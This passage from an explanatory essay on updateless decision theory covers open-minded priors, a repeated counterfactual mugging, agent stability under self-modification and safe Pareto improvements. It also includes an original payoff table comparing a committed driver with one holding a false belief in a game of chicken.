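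They also ask when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. One reason would be that others can predict a closed-minded agent more easily, which makes its policy a more effective commitment. The pressure to lock in a policy early would then return.

It is also unclear what the revised prior should be. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but critics point out that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that standard Bayesian theory, in which a person starts with probabilities and adjusts them to the evidence, can handle such discoveries. Even so, Alice would have to decide what prior probability to give crazy opponents, and her choice between swerving and crashing depends on that number.

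### Later work

Demski defended the open-minded approach to updateless decision theory (UDT) in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He starts from a counterfactual mugging in which the stranger returns the next week, says he is still using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. Ada's original prior still gives tails an even chance, so the calculation is the same and she should pay again. After a year of weekly visits, she would have paid $5,200 for the sake of an outcome she always knew had not happened. An agent that can never revise its prior would keep paying for as long as the stranger returned.

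In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study whether agents keep their properties over time, which matters for any system that can modify itself or build a successor. Löb's theorem had created obstacles for earlier work on agents that rely on logical proof. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected payoff, including several kinds of updateless agent. Such stability would help others rely on an agent's policy, but it would not help two agents whose stable policies are incompatible.

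The Center on Long-Term Risk has put more effort into reducing the damage when policies clash. Its 2026 agenda favours safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require agents to agree on what is fair, which updateless agents with different priors may never do. But for the two drivers, a fallback that gives each of them 1 when both stand firm would make standing firm worth 1 + 3r. This is more than 1 + r whenever the prior gives the other driver some chance of being flexible. The optimists in the first row of the table would get 1 instead of 0, but the cautious pair in the last row would also stand firm and get 1 instead of 2.

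The agenda also raises the possibility that mistakes about decision theory will not correct themselves. An agent may discover its factual errors, but it judges the results of its decision theory by that theory's own standards. The attitudes of early AI systems, or of the people who build them, could therefore shape how later systems bargain.

### A wrong prior and a false belief

Both an updateless policy and a false belief can make Ada hold when holding is no longer her best response, but they reduce her payoff by different amounts if she has misjudged Ben. The table, an original calculation, gives her total payoff from ten meetings with the same Ben, who moves first each time. The first Ben in the table knows how she will behave and maximises his total payoff.

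| Ada | Ben adapts to her | Ben always holds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, always gives her best response | 10 | 10 |
| Thinks a crash would pay her 2, until she has one | 9 | 9 |
| Accurate, never gives way | 40 | 0 |
| Accurate, gives way after eight crashes | 40 | 2 |

A crash shows the mistaken Ada that she is wrong, so she yields after the first one and loses little against a Ben who always holds. But a Ben who understands this will crash once on purpose and get 4 in each of the other nine meetings, just as Alice's opponent held his course to make her think of crazy drivers.

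An Ada who never gives way can't be taught like this, but for the same reason she can't limit her losses. If she planned to give way after seven crashes, an adaptable Ben would hold out through all seven and get 12, compared with 10 from yielding every time. To deter him, she has to be willing to crash eight times in ten meetings. If she thinks that 90 per cent of drivers adapt, never giving way looks worth 36. If only 10 per cent in fact do, it is worth 4, while the accurate Ada, who gives way at once, gets 10.

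A false belief can be just as harmful if its holder's experience can't correct it, like the belief about demand in He and Libgober's model. An Ada who never learned the payoff from a crash would also get 40 from the first Ben and 0 from the second. But she would do worse than the updateless Ada in other situations. If she could see whether a boulder blocked the road, she would drive into it when it did, because she would expect 2 from a crash and 1 from yielding. She would average 2, while an Ada with accurate beliefs would average 2.5, whether or not she was updateless.

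The mistaken Ada would also turn down help. Suppose she and Ben are about to crash, and someone offers them a way to pull over that is worth 1 to each of them. She refuses because she expects 2 from the crash. The updateless Ada knows that the crash would be worth nothing to her, so she can accept, provided that her willingness to accept doesn't encourage drivers like Ben to stand firm in the first place.
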